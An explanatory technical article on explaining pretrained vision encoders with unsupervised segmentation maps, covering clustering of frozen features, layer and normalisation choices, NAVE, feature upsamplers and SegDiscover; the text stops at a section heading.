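# Using unsupervised semantic segmentation to explain what a pretrained vision encoder has learned

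## What it means to explain an encoder with a segmentation map

An image encoder is the part of a vision network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, before the network predicts any class. To see what a trained encoder has learned, researchers can group those lists by similarity and colour each pixel by its group, which produces a segmentation map.

A network might give the label "bicycle" to a photograph of a street with a road, parked cars, a cyclist, houses and sky. Saliency maps help explain why it chose that label by scoring each pixel's importance to the output. Segmentation maps help answer a different question, which Boubekki, Fadel and Mair ask in *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation*: "What does the encoder capture prior to considering a label?" This includes whether the encoder computed similar numbers for the road and the pavement, or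 for the cyclist and the pedestrians. Such distinctions may not have affected the label, and an explanation of the label would leave most of them out.

### From pixels to feature vectors

A digital image is a grid of pixels with three colour values each. The encoder turns it into a coarser grid in which each cell holds a feature vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers.

Convolutional networks, the older of the two main designs, slide small filters over the image in successive layers, so each vector depends on a wider neighbourhood in deeper layers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. The network converts each patch into a vector (768 numbers in the "Base" size), adds a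 second vector that marks the patch's position, and passes the sequence through layers of self-attention, in which every patch can take in information from every other. The output vector for each patch is its patch token. One extra token, the class token, summarises the whole image, and a small classification head, which is not part of the encoder, predicts the image's label from it.

The token for a patch of sky also contains information about the rest of the image, which attention mixes in, and about the patch's location, which comes from the position vector. Two tokens can therefore be similar because their patches show similar things or because the patches are in similar places. The tendency of features to cluster by location across images is called the positional effect.

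Each feature vector is a point in the encoder's latent space, and nearness in that space is the encoder's measure of likeness. A common way to compute it is the cosine similarity of two vectors $f$ and $g$,

$$\cos(f,g) = \frac{f \cdot g}{|f|\,|g|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

How closely the similarity between features tracks image content varies between encoders, so it has to be measured for each one. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation by Distilling Feature Correspondences* (Hamilton, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured it for DINO, an encoder trained without human labels. The test used the cosine similarity between the features at two locations in an image to predict whether human annotators had given both locations the same class. With the similarity threshold set so that 90% of the predicted matches were right, this method found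 half of all true matches. Features from MoCo v2, another encoder trained without labels, did much worse on the same test.

Clustering turns nearness into groups. The usual algorithm, k-means, needs a number of groups $K$ from its user. It places $K$ centroids in the latent space, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the mean of its vectors, and repeats. *PiCIE* (2021), a method for segmenting images without labels, states the objective for whole image collections as

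$$\min_{y,\mu} \sum_{i,p} \lVert f(x_i)[p] - \mu_{y_{ip}} \rVert^2,$$

where $f(x_i)[p]$ is the feature vector at location $p$ of image $x_i$, $y_{ip}$ is the number of its cluster, and $\mu$ stands for the centroids. The sum runs over images as well as locations. That detail is what lets one colour mean the same thing in two different photographs.

### How training shapes the features

Which vectors end up near each other depends on the task the encoder was trained on. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (Yu, Franzen and colleagues, 2026) compares ten vision transformers that differ mainly in their training task. The simplest case is the supervised transformer, which learned to predict human-given labels for the images in ImageNet-21K.

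MoCo v3 uses contrastive training, in which the network receives altered copies of many images and learns to produce similar vectors for copies of the same image and dissimilar vectors for copies of different images. In masked image modelling, a network learns to fill in hidden parts of an image; the Masked Autoencoder (MAE) reconstructs the missing patches. OpenCLIP was trained on pairs of images and texts to bring each image's vector close to that of its text.

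Contrastive training and masked image modelling are both self-supervised, meaning they need no human labels. The boundary between them is not sharp. DINO trains one copy of a network to match the output of another. Yu and colleagues class it as contrastive, although methods of this type may not explicitly push different images apart. They class its successors, DINOv2 and DINOv3, as masked image modelling.

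An encoder that only has to label whole images can rely on a small part of each one. *PiCIE* gives the example of a system that recognises pictures of houses by their roof tiles and ignores everything else. It is hard to tell from the labels how much an encoder has learned about the rest of the scene. A segmentation map assigns every pixel to a segment, so we can at least ask what the encoder has learned about each part of the image.

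### Segmentation with and without labels

Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel to a class, such as road, car or sky. In the supervised version, people label a large set of images pixel by pixel and a network learns to reproduce their labels. This network can include an existing encoder. For example, *DINOv3* (2025) feeds features from four of the encoder's layers to a decoder and trains the decoder on labelled images. Good results show that the features contain enough information to recover the human classes, but not how the features group when nobody supplies the classes.

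Unsupervised semantic segmentation uses no labels. The algorithm must find groups of similar content that recur across images and mark where they occur. It numbers these groups, or clusters, but doesn't name them. When a person looks through the members of cluster 14 and finds that they all show tree foliage, the cluster becomes a concept. In this field, a concept is a cluster interpreted as a kind of visual content, whether or not a word for it exists.

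Separating individual objects is a different task, called instance segmentation. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) counted an average of 11.8 vehicles per image in their finely labelled street photographs. A semantic map gives all of them the same colour, so a row of parked cars that merges into one strip is not an error.

Most research on unsupervised segmentation aims at better segmentations, so its methods don't always show what the original encoder learned. *PiCIE* changes the encoder's weights during clustering, so its maps describe the altered encoder. Hamilton and colleagues freeze the encoder's weights but train a small network on top that sharpens the groups. They found that their trained system predicts human labels better than the DINO features it learned from, but part of what its maps show comes from the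 added network. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues cluster the frozen features directly and accept lower scores.

### Two datasets and two scores

Nearly all the evidence comes from two collections of labelled images. One is *COCO-Stuff* (Caesar, Uijlings and Ferrari, 2016), which labels 164,000 photographs of everyday scenes with 80 classes of "things" (objects with a definite shape, like cars and people) and 91 classes of "stuff" (shapeless regions, like grass and sky). Stuff covers 69.1% of the pixels. Unsupervised studies use a coarser version. *SegDiscover* (Huang, Chen and Rudin, 2022), for example, follows earlier work in merging the classes into 27, 15 of stuff and 12 of things.

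The other collection is Cityscapes, which Cordts and colleagues recorded from a moving car in 50 cities, most of them German. It has 5,000 finely labelled images and 30 classes. The original benchmark scores 19 of these classes, while work on unsupervised segmentation commonly scores 27, as *MSSSeg* (2025) does. Results on the two collections may not carry over to other scenery. *ProGuT* (2026) reports that label-free methods recover only a few large, uniform regions in forest images.

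The human labels are a little uncertain. When three annotators labelled the same 30 COCO-Stuff images, each pair agreed on 73.6% of the labels on average, though they used the full list of classes rather than the merged 27. In a similar test on Cityscapes, agreement was 96%.

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the correct class. Mean intersection over union, or mIoU, first computes for each class

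$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the pixels of the class that the map gets right, $FP$ the pixels it wrongly adds to the class, and $FN$ the pixels of the class it misses. It then averages over the classes. Suppose a tiny street scene has 100 pixels, and the map assigns eight of the ten pedestrian pixels to the road:

| Class | Labelled pixels | Right (TP) | Wrongly added (FP) | Missed (FN) | IoU |
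|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 70 | 70 | 8 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Building | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Pedestrian | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0.20 |

Pixel accuracy is 92%, and mIoU is 70%. The pedestrian has all but vanished, which barely shows in the accuracy because pedestrians cover so little of the picture. (In practice one adds up the counts over the whole test set before dividing.)

Even a low mIoU can overstate how good a map is. Cordts and colleagues made a prediction that ignores the test image and gives each pixel the class most common at that position in the training labels. It scored about 10% on Cityscapes, because roads tend to lie at the bottom of a street photograph.

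Both scores measure whether a map is a good segmentation by human standards, but not its faithfulness, meaning whether it accurately describes the encoder. If an encoder computes very different features for wet and dry asphalt, a faithful map would show two colours where the annotators wrote "road", and would score lower as a result.

### What a map claims

When two regions of a map share a colour, it means only that their features have the same nearest centroid. The regions need not touch. In a chest X-ray that Boubekki and colleagues examined, the two lungs had the same colour. Colours can be compared across images, for example between the road in one photograph and the road in the next, only if the images were clustered together.

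Even within one map, colour only roughly indicates how far apart two vectors are. Two vectors on opposite sides of a cluster share a colour, but they can be further apart than two neighbouring vectors separated by a cluster boundary.

The clustering takes place outside the network, after the encoder has finished, so the map does not show that the network uses the grouping. Boubekki and colleagues point out that retraining only the classifier leaves their maps unchanged. They count this as an advantage, and for studying encoders it is one. But two networks with the same encoder have identical maps even if their classification heads are quite different, so the map cannot show which regions either network's answer depends on.

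The groups in a segmentation map also need not match human categories. *PiCIE* remarks that if clusters are merely compact in feature space, "there is no reason why these clusters must be semantic". The user also chooses the number of clusters. Boubekki and colleagues mapped a portrait of a woman surrounded by flowers. With three clusters, the map separated her hair from the flowers, and with ten, it gave the upper and lower flowers different colours. They attribute this split to the flowers' context, but the flowers' position in the frame could also produce it, and one map is not enough to tell which did. Yu and colleagues found such an effect of position in the keys of MAE (vectors that the network computes inside its attention layers), where the bottom-left corners of different photographs consistently fell into one cluster, whatever they showed.

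### From single neurons to whole maps

Researchers were looking for concepts inside networks before they used segmentation maps to do so. Huang and colleagues trace this search to work that compared single neurons with concepts people had already defined and labelled. Most neurons turned out to have no interpretable meaning. Boubekki and colleagues recount that work on Net2Vec, a 2018 method, also found that different neurons share the same information. Researchers then tried representing each concept as a weighted combination of neurons, which is a direction in latent space. They still had to supply the list of concepts, so they could not find a concept that nobody had thought to label.

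Clustering removed the need for a predefined list of concepts. In 2019 Ghorbani and colleagues grouped image patches by their position in latent space and treated each group as a concept. Huang and colleagues argued that work of this kind either relied on human labels, if only through the classifier under study, or failed to find several concepts in one image. In 2022 they proposed treating concept discovery as unsupervised semantic segmentation, in which every pixel belongs to exactly one concept. Their method, SegDiscover, cuts images into segments before clustering. They suggested that one could swap in any pretrained encoder and read the resulting clusters and maps as an explanation of its latent space. The clusters would describe what the encoder has learned in general, and each map would show where those concepts appear in a given image. They also acknowledge that some pixels may belong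 to no meaningful concept but still be assigned to one.

SegDiscover's main purpose was to discover concepts, and explanation was secondary. Explanation was the whole aim for Boubekki and colleagues, and for Yu and colleagues. The latter say that their clustering procedure, which segmentation researchers had long used to improve their scores, is not new. They used it to compare encoders.

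## Making a segmentation map from frozen features

A researcher turns a frozen encoder's output into a map by choosing the images, picking a layer and feature type, normalising the vectors, clustering them, assigning each location to its nearest centroid, and enlarging the result to the size of the original image. Every step involves choices, some of which change the map a great deal.

Yu and colleagues keep the number of choices small because they think any tuning towards a particular task and dataset distorts the original latent space and hides how the encoder's training arranged it. Segmentation systems that rely on such tuning also have many settings, so if two encoders give different maps, it is hard to tell whether the encoders or the settings caused the difference. The researchers' protocol therefore fits only a set of centroids, with no trained decoder, no elaborate post-processing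 and no rounds in which a network learns from its own earlier maps.

The choice of images determines which clusters can form. If no photograph contains snow, no centroid will represent snow, even if the encoder's features for it are distinctive. Yu and colleagues use COCO-Stuff as their main collection because its scenes vary more in layout than those in other common benchmarks. In a collection of street photographs, a cluster that covers the bottom of every frame could reflect either the road or the positional effect.

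### Which layer, and which vectors

A Base-size vision transformer has 12 layers and a Large one has 24. Each layer produces four sets of vectors that can be clustered. Self-attention computes a query, a key and a value for every patch, and the better patch A's query matches patch B's key, the more of B's value is mixed into A. A small feed-forward network then processes each patch separately, and its output is the patch token for that layer. Attention runs in several parallel "heads". Yu and colleagues join the heads' vectors end to end, then cluster keys, queries, values and tokens separately at every layer.

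Yu and colleagues found that tokens gave the highest mIoU for every encoder they tested except the Large MAE. Many earlier methods used keys instead. They trace this preference partly to a study that tested only DINO, whose keys do nearly as well as its tokens, and partly to methods that segment each image on its own. Those methods have to find an object's outline within one photograph, so they don't need the features of a dog in one photograph to resemble those of a dog in another.

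Kaltampanidis, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2025), in *Which Direction to Choose?*, favoured keys, using a different test. They took vectors from the last layer of DINO and of MAE and trained a linear classifier for each concept in Broden, a collection of about 63,000 densely labelled images. Keys reached the highest accuracy for both encoders, 0.721, where guessing gives 0.5. The two results are compatible because a classifier trained on labels can ignore directions in latent space unrelated to the concept, such as those that carry position. K-means has no labels, so every direction counts towards the distance. Keys may therefore contain a distinction that a map made from them doesn't show.

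The best layer is often not the last. Yu and colleagues found this for segmentation and for a matching task, in which they marked a point in one photograph and looked for the point in a second photograph with the most similar features. Among Base-size encoders, OpenCLIP matched best at layer 8 of 12, the supervised transformer at layer 9 and DINOv3 at layer 11. The supervised transformer and OpenCLIP got much worse after their best layers. Yu and colleagues suggest that because these two encoders learned from labels or captions for whole images, their features close to the output summarise the whole image and keep less local detail.

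Many of their comparisons use the layer with the highest mIoU. This is a sensible way to measure how much the positional effect disturbs an encoder's best features, but it brings human labels into an otherwise unsupervised procedure, because it selects the layer whose segmentation best matches the human annotations. The last layer is the better choice for studying what the encoder passes to its classification head, even if its mIoU is lower.

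### The final layer normalisation

Anyone who uses the last layer has to decide whether to take the tokens before or after the transformer's final layer normalisation. For a token $x$, this operation subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the token's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each channel by a learned weight and adds a learned offset:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

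Yu and colleagues clustered the last layer's tokens both ways. For DINOv3, the normalisation alone raised the segmentation score by about 15 points. Other encoders gained or lost much less:

| Encoder | Change with normalisation, Base | Change with normalisation, Large |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | +15.34 | +15.75 |
| OpenCLIP | +3.48 | −1.37 |
| Supervised transformer | +3.07 | +1.75 |
| MAE | +2.55 | +4.69 |
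| DINOv2 | −1.31 | −1.04 |
| MoCo v3 | −6.38 | not tested |

They leave the cause open. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so dividing by $\sigma$ cannot by itself change which centroid is nearest, but the learned weights can because they shrink some channels relative to others. One guess is that a few channels of DINOv3 have very large values that differ little between kinds of content, so they dominate the cosine until the weights reduce them. In the matching task, the same step lowered DINOv3's score by 2.89 points in the Base size and raised it by 2.18 in the Large, so it doesn't always improve the features.

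The normalised and unnormalised tokens both come from the frozen encoder, and either set is reasonable to examine. But someone who clustered DINOv3's unnormalised tokens could easily conclude that the encoder had learned little about scenes. Yu and colleagues use the normalised tokens whenever they cluster the last layer.

### Clustering across images

Ordinary k-means goes through every vector in each round, which is too slow for a large collection. At 196 patches per image, 100,000 photographs give almost 20 million vectors. Yu and colleagues use an online version that processes 24 images at a time. For each batch, it assigns every patch vector to the centroid with the highest cosine similarity, then moves the centroids slightly to reduce their distance from the vectors assigned to them. They run 5,000 steps with Adam, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.005. Because the same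 centroids carry over from batch to batch, they come to represent content that recurs across photographs.

The starting centroids come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Yu and colleagues apply PCA to patch vectors from the first 96 batches, about 2,300 images, and use the top 27 directions as starting centroids, one for each class in the merged version of COCO-Stuff. Only a centroid's direction matters under cosine similarity, so a principal component can serve as a centroid even if no patch vector lies near it.

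To draw a map, they first enlarge the grid of patch vectors to the full size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest patch vectors. Each pixel then gets the number of its nearest centroid:

$$\hat{y}_{hw} = \arg\max_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}} \frac{\hat{f}_{hw} \cdot c_k}{\lVert \hat{f}_{hw} \rVert \, \lVert c_k \rVert},$$

where $\hat{f}_{hw}$ is the interpolated vector at row $h$ and column $w$, and $c_k$ is centroid $k$.

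Angles may not be the right measure. Kaltampanidis and colleagues also tested a rule based on cosine similarity, which assigns a patch to a concept if its vector lies within a certain angle of the concept's average vector. With 500 labelled images per concept, the best accuracy was 0.574 for DINO and 0.622 for MAE, not far above guessing, though accuracy was much higher for textures (0.840 with MAE's queries). They did not subtract the average feature vector before measuring angles, and doing so might have helped.

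Their result doesn't carry over directly to clustering. They gave each concept its own cone and tested whether a vector fell inside it, while a segmentation map assigns each vector to the most similar centroid. The border between two clusters is then the set of vectors equally similar to both centroids, which is a plane through the origin and not the edge of a cone. Still, the gap between their two rules is a reason not to read too much into a missing boundary, since two regions can share a colour even if a linear classifier could tell their features apart.

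### From 196 vectors to a full-size map

An encoder with 16 × 16-pixel patches turns a 224 × 224-pixel image into 14 × 14 = 196 vectors, one for every 256 pixels. Suppose for simplicity that each vector has two entries and that there are two centroids, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If two neighbouring patches have the vectors (0.9, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.8), interpolation assigns their average, (0.6, 0.5), to the point halfway between the patch centres.

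| Vector | Cosine with (1, 0) | Cosine with (0, 1) | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.98 | 0.22 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.77 | 0.64 | 1 |
| (0.3, 0.8) | 0.35 | 0.94 | 2 |

The midpoint goes to cluster 1, so the boundary lies to the right of it. At a fraction $t$ of the way from the left centre to the right one, the interpolated vector is $(0.9 - 0.6t,\ 0.2 + 0.6t)$. The two entries are equal at the boundary, where $t = 0.7/1.2 \approx 0.58$. The centres are 16 pixels apart, so the boundary is 9.3 pixels from the left centre, or 1.3 pixels inside the right-hand patch. If we had assigned the patches to clusters first and enlarged the colours afterwards, the boundary would have followed the edge between the patches, at 8 pixels.

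The encoder computes one vector for each patch and nothing for the pixels in between, so it doesn't measure the exact position of a boundary. The real edge in the photograph could be several pixels away from the one in the segmentation map. Smooth outlines in the map come from interpolation.

Interpolation can also produce a segment whose cluster contains no patch. If we add a third centroid that points along (1, 1), both patches keep their clusters, since each is still closer to its old centroid. But some of the interpolated vectors between them are closest to the new centroid, so a strip about 12 pixels wide, from 3.3 to 15.4 pixels, gets the third colour. A thin band along the border of two large regions may therefore be only an average of its neighbours, and it is worth checking whether any patch vector belongs to its cluster before interpreting it.

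A patch that straddles two objects causes a related problem. Yu and colleagues show a failed match where the marked point lay in a patch containing both a human and a horse's ear. The encoder had mixed the two into one vector, and the best matches in the other photograph fell on a person's chest or shoulder. Enlarging the grid spreads the mixture over more pixels but doesn't separate it.

### Joining several depths

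NAVE (Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations), the method of Boubekki and colleagues, takes features from several depths of the encoder at once. It divides the encoder into blocks, such as the four stages of a ResNet (a widely used convolutional network), and its user selects some of the blocks and a number of clusters $K$. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Find the shallowest selected block. Its grid sets the resolution of the map. Create an empty table with one row for every location on that grid in every image.
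2. Pass the images through the encoder, one block after another.
3. After each selected block, enlarge the output to the grid from step 1.
4. Flatten the enlarged output so that each location becomes a row and each channel a column.
5. Divide each row by its length.
6. Multiply it by $C_{\min}/(1+C_b)$, where $C_{\min}$ is the number of channels in the shallowest selected block and $C_b$ the number in the current one.
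7. Append the columns to the table.
8. After the last block, run k-means on the rows of the table and arrange the resulting cluster numbers as maps.

Each row of the finished table is a "composite pixel", which describes one location at several depths.

Step 6 has the side effect of giving blocks with more channels less weight in the clustering. Boubekki and colleagues explain steps 5 and 6 as a way to balance blocks with different numbers of channels, but after step 5 every block already contributes a vector of length 1. For a ResNet34 they recommend the last three blocks, which have 128, 256 and 512 channels, so step 6 multiplies their vectors by roughly 1, 0.5 and 0.25. K-means uses squared distances, so, other things being equal, the deepest block counts about a sixteenth as much as the shallowest.

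The paper's own tests give little support for this step. In one, a classifier predicted an image's label from the share of the map that each cluster covers. On STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was right 90.2% of the time with step 5 alone, 88.2% with neither step and 86.2% with both. In a test of how well segments match objects, using both steps scored highest, but only by about one point.

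The evidence for using several depths is mainly visual. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the scene is easier to recognise in the map from the last three blocks of a ResNet50 than in the map from the last two, and maps from the last block alone are coarse in all the examples. Shallow blocks have finer grids and respond to edges and texture, while deep blocks respond to larger patterns and are closer to what the classification head receives. A joint map can combine outlines from the shallow blocks with groupings from the deep ones.

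However, a more recognisable map is not necessarily a better account of what the encoder has learned. The more closely its outlines follow the edges in the photograph, the more of it one could draw without a deep network. Boubekki and colleagues treat the choice of blocks as a trade-off and suggest using the last three for ResNet34 and smaller networks and the last two for ResNet50 and larger ones.

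For vision transformers they use only the last block. Every layer of a transformer has the same grid of patches, so a shallower layer would add no resolution. With one block selected, the joining steps drop out, and NAVE amounts to k-means on tokens of length 1. For such vectors,

$$\lVert f-g \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(f,g),$$

so ordinary distance ranks pairs of tokens in the same order as cosine similarity. On a transformer, then, the main difference between NAVE and the protocol of Yu and colleagues is which images go into the clustering.

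### One image or many

NAVE can run on a single photograph. All $K$ clusters are then used for that photograph, so the map can separate parts of a scene that would share a cluster in a large collection. But k-means always returns $K$ clusters, so with $K=5$ it will divide a photograph of a clear sky into five, and the map doesn't show how slight the differences between them are.

Boubekki and colleagues recommend fitting the clusters on a set of images from one class, so that each cluster keeps the same meaning across images. By default, they fit a separate k-means for each training class and merge all the centroids. Ten classes of handwritten digits with 20 clusters each give 200 centroids.

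This method uses class labels, and it can create distinctions that the encoder doesn't make. Suppose the photographs of cows and of sheep are both full of grass, and the encoder computes nearly the same features for all of it. Clustering the cow images will place a centroid among the grass features, and so will clustering the sheep images. When the two sets of centroids are combined, the boundary between these two centroids splits the grass features, so similar patches of grass get different colours. Fitting one set of centroids to all images together, as Yu and colleagues do, makes this less likely, although k-means may still split a large group if there are more clusters than distinct groups.

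It is unclear how much the choice of images affects the scores. In one segmentation test, Boubekki and colleagues compared fitting new clusters on every batch of test images with fitting them once, on the first batch. Fitting them once worked better, which the researchers call surprising and do not explain.

### K-means and the three-colour picture

Researchers often visualise features without clustering them. They compute the first three principal components of the patch vectors and use each patch's scores on them as its red, green and blue values. Patches with similar scores get similar colours, and gradual changes in the features appear as gradual shading.

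Boubekki and colleagues compared this approach with k-means on the portrait of a woman among flowers, using tokens from the last layer of a small DINOv2 transformer. They made the PCA segmentation by assigning each location to the component with the largest absolute score there, and they ran both methods with 3, 6 and 10 components or clusters. The PCA map isolated the face but merged the hair with the flowers at every setting, and it barely changed beyond six components. The k-means map already separated the hair from the flowers with three clusters, and it gained detail as the number of clusters increased.

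The comparison puts PCA at an unnecessary disadvantage because taking the absolute value discards the sign. Suppose sky scores +5 on some component and road scores −5. The rule gives them the same colour even though they lie at opposite ends of the component. In the ordinary three-colour picture, one would be bright and the other dark. So the test shows that principal components make poor clusters, but PCA may still be a useful way to look at features.

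The three-colour PCA picture shows only three dimensions, so two kinds of content that differ only along the seventh component look identical in it. K-means compares vectors along all their dimensions and can separate the two, but it draws hard edges even where features change gradually, as they might across a lawn. The shading of a PCA picture shows such gradual changes better, so it makes sense to look at both.

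### The number of clusters and the random start

There is no single correct number of clusters, $K$, for an encoder. Yu and colleagues use 27 because the merged COCO-Stuff labels have 27 classes, which makes scoring convenient but is unrelated to the features. When they raised $K$ to 97, the Large version of iBOT, another self-supervised transformer, separated eyes, noses, ears and necks, while the Base version did so much less. A map with 27 clusters would not have shown that the larger encoder makes those distinctions.

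Boubekki and colleagues suggest choosing the number of clusters, $K$, either to suit the task or by the elbow method, which increases $K$ until further clusters hardly reduce the distances to the centroids. They used five clusters for their object localisation tests, which count how often the best-fitting segment overlaps a labelled object well enough, and report that five did best overall. But the effect of adding clusters varied with the photographs. With a ResNet50, going from five clusters to seven lowered the score from 61.2 to 44.1 on PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs and raised it from 57.3 to 60.0 on 20,000 COCO images.

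Another option is to estimate the number of groups from the features. *Hierarchy-Agnostic Unsupervised Segmentation* (Rossetti and Pirri, 2024) treats an image as a network of pixels, with each link weighted by the similarity of the two pixels' feature vectors. If the network consisted of $k$ separate groups, a matrix derived from the links (the graph Laplacian) would have exactly $k$ eigenvalues equal to zero. Real features never separate so cleanly, so the method finds the largest gap between successive small eigenvalues, splits the image into the number of groups indicated by that gap, and repeats the process inside each group. This produces a tree that runs from whole regions down to parts such as the wheels of a car. The method avoids a fixed $K$, but its rules for when to stop splitting need thresholds, which Rossetti and Pirri set by experiment for each dataset. It also works on one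 image at a time, so it cannot show which regions recur across images.

The result of k-means also depends on where the centroids start. The algorithm stops when no small move of the centroids improves the fit, so it can stop at many different solutions. Rossetti and Pirri call this a critical flaw of clustering high-dimensional features directly, because finding a good solution would take many restarts. Boubekki and colleagues acknowledge that their maps vary with the random start. They mention hierarchical clustering as an alternative that gives the same answer every time, but the computing resources it needs grow with the square of the number of pixels.

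Yu and colleagues start the clustering from principal components, which removes most of the randomness from the first step. They tested how sensitive the score was to the patches used for this start and to the batch size, but only for the Base version of DINOv3. Even a stable score would not guarantee a stable map, because two clusterings can agree equally well with the labels and still group some regions differently. A simple safeguard for a single map is to run the clustering several times and trust only the groupings that recur.

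### Do sharper maps show more of the encoder?

*JAFAR* (2025) notes that encoders commonly shrink each side of an image by a factor of 14 to 16, which makes their feature maps coarse. Feeding in a larger image gives a finer map but requires more computation. At 448 by 448 pixels, the example above would have 784 patches instead of 196, and because self-attention compares every patch with every other, the number of comparisons would grow sixteenfold. The larger image may also differ in size from those used in training, which can change the features.

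Feature upsamplers are separate programs that estimate a vector for each pixel from the patch vectors and the original photograph. The older ones need no training. Joint bilateral upsampling, for instance, averages nearby patch vectors, giving more weight to patches whose colour in the photograph is close to the pixel's. According to *PixelUp* (2026), such filters follow texture and colour rather than content.

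Newer upsamplers learn the weights. *AnyUp* (Wimmer, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that works with any encoder. It computes a query for each pixel from the photograph, and a key for each nearby patch from the patch vectors and a shrunken copy of the photograph. Comparing the query with the keys gives the weights, and the pixel's new vector is the weighted average of the original patch vectors. During training, the upsampler receives a whole image at low resolution and learns to predict the features that the encoder produces for an enlarged crop of it.

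The weights seem to depend very little on the encoder's features. Wimmer and colleagues removed the patch vectors from the keys, so that only colour and position could determine the weights. The score on COCO-Stuff, with a linear classifier trained on the enlarged features, fell from 62.16 to 61.97, while bilinear interpolation scored 59.48. The patch vectors were still being averaged, but weights computed from the photograph alone gave nearly all of the improvement over bilinear interpolation.

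They also tested whether the enlarged vectors stay in the encoder's latent space by taking a linear classifier trained to segment images from DINOv2's original patch vectors and applying it, unchanged, to the output of several upsamplers. The classifier reached an mIoU of 39.73 with bilinear interpolation, 40.83 with AnyUp, and 4.27 with LoftUp, an upsampler trained with the help of masks from a large segmentation model. LoftUp's output may be very useful to a classifier trained on it, but clusters of that output would reflect LoftUp more than DINOv2.

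Horikawa, Toida and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorUp*, make the division of labour explicit. Their upsampler starts from plain interpolation and adds a learned correction,

$$\hat{F} = F_{\text{anchor}} + \alpha\,(F_{\text{learn}} - F_{\text{anchor}}),$$

where $F_{\text{anchor}}$ is the interpolated feature map, $F_{\text{learn}}$ a second estimate guided by the photograph, and $\alpha$ a single learned number between 0 and 1. The correction turns out to be nearly flat inside regions and concentrated on contours, fine repeated structure and the borders between objects and their shadows. As for where the extra detail in the high-resolution features comes from, they write that it "has to come from the image".

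In a sharpened map, the grouping of large regions still comes mostly from the encoder, but the photograph determines where the outlines run. A crisp line around a cyclist therefore doesn't show that the encoder located the cyclist to the pixel. Not all upsamplers improve segmentation over interpolation, either. When Horikawa and colleagues trained linear classifiers on Cityscapes with seven encoders, bilinear interpolation averaged 56.79, AnyUp 56.82 and AnchorUp 60.77. With DINOv3, bilinear interpolation scored 2.5 points higher than AnyUp.

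The encoder may well have computed finer detail than a map of its patches shows. Wimmer and colleagues point out that a patch vector almost certainly holds some information about where things are within the patch, since other researchers have tried to reconstruct images from such vectors. An upsampler that only averages whole patch vectors cannot recover this information, so it fills in the detail from the photograph instead.

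## SegDiscover: cutting images into segments before clustering

Huang and colleagues proposed SegDiscover in April 2022 as a way to explain latent spaces through segmentation. It cuts a photograph into pieces by colour, encodes each piece separately, clusters the pieces, and trains a new network on the resulting labels. The protocol of Yu and colleagues instead encodes the whole photograph and then groups the vectors this produces.

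SegDiscover is based on the assumptions that an image consists of connected regions, each belonging to one concept, and that regions of the same concept usually look alike. It also assumes that context can distinguish different concepts when they look alike, as a patch of sky and a patch of swimming pool can. The cutting step relies on regions being connected, the clustering step on their visual similarity, and the final training on context.

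### Cutting the photograph by colour

SegDiscover first divides each image into superpixels, small connected regions of similar colour, using an algorithm that Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher published in 2004. Every pixel begins as its own region. The algorithm goes through pairs of neighbouring pixels, from most to least similar in colour, and joins their regions if the difference between the regions is small compared with the differences inside each one. It allows a larger difference when a region is small.

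It then absorbs any region below a minimum size into a neighbour. For an image of height $H$ and width $W$, Huang and colleagues set this minimum, in pixels, to

$$m = \max\left(\frac{H}{768}\cdot\frac{W}{1024}\cdot 5000,\; 250\right).$$

Unless the image is very small, $m$ is 0.64% of its area. In a full-size Cityscapes frame of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, $m$ is 13,333 pixels. A pedestrian 60 pixels wide and 180 tall covers only 10,800 pixels, so the superpixel that contains the pedestrian must also contain some road or wall, even before the encoder runs.

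Some of the remaining superpixels are awkward fragments, such as two parts of the same bedroom wall. To find them, Huang and colleagues compute a shape measure, the perimeter divided by the square root of the area:

$$p = \frac{\text{perimeter}}{\sqrt{\text{area}}}.$$

A piece counts as a fragment if $p > 9$, where $p$ is its perimeter divided by the square root of its area, or if it covers less than $0.001\,p^2$ of the image. A square of any size has $p = 4$, so it counts as a fragment if it covers less than 1.6% of the image. A strip has $p > 9$ once it is more than about 18 times as long as it is wide. The algorithm checks the three neighbours that share the most border with the fragment and merges it into the first one with a similar average hue, so a grey lamp post in front of a grey wall could easily become part of the wall.

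### One vector for each piece

SegDiscover draws the smallest box around each segment, fills the rest of the box with the dataset's average colour, resizes the result and passes it through the encoder. The default encoder is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with DeepCluster-V2, a self-supervised method in which the network learns to predict cluster assignments.

This gives each piece one vector, regardless of its size. When researchers cluster patch tokens, a sky that fills half the photograph contributes half the vectors, and a street sign perhaps one or two. In SegDiscover, the sky and the sign can count equally, so small objects that are cut out as their own pieces have more influence on where the centroids end up.

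The crop also hides the piece's position in the frame, which removes nearly all of the positional effect. This is an advantage, since *INSID3* (2026), a method that segments an object in one image from a marked example in another, has to correct for this effect in DINOv3's features. But the crop hides the surroundings too, which may be the only thing that distinguishes a piece of sky from a piece of pool.

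### Why k-means needs a second stage

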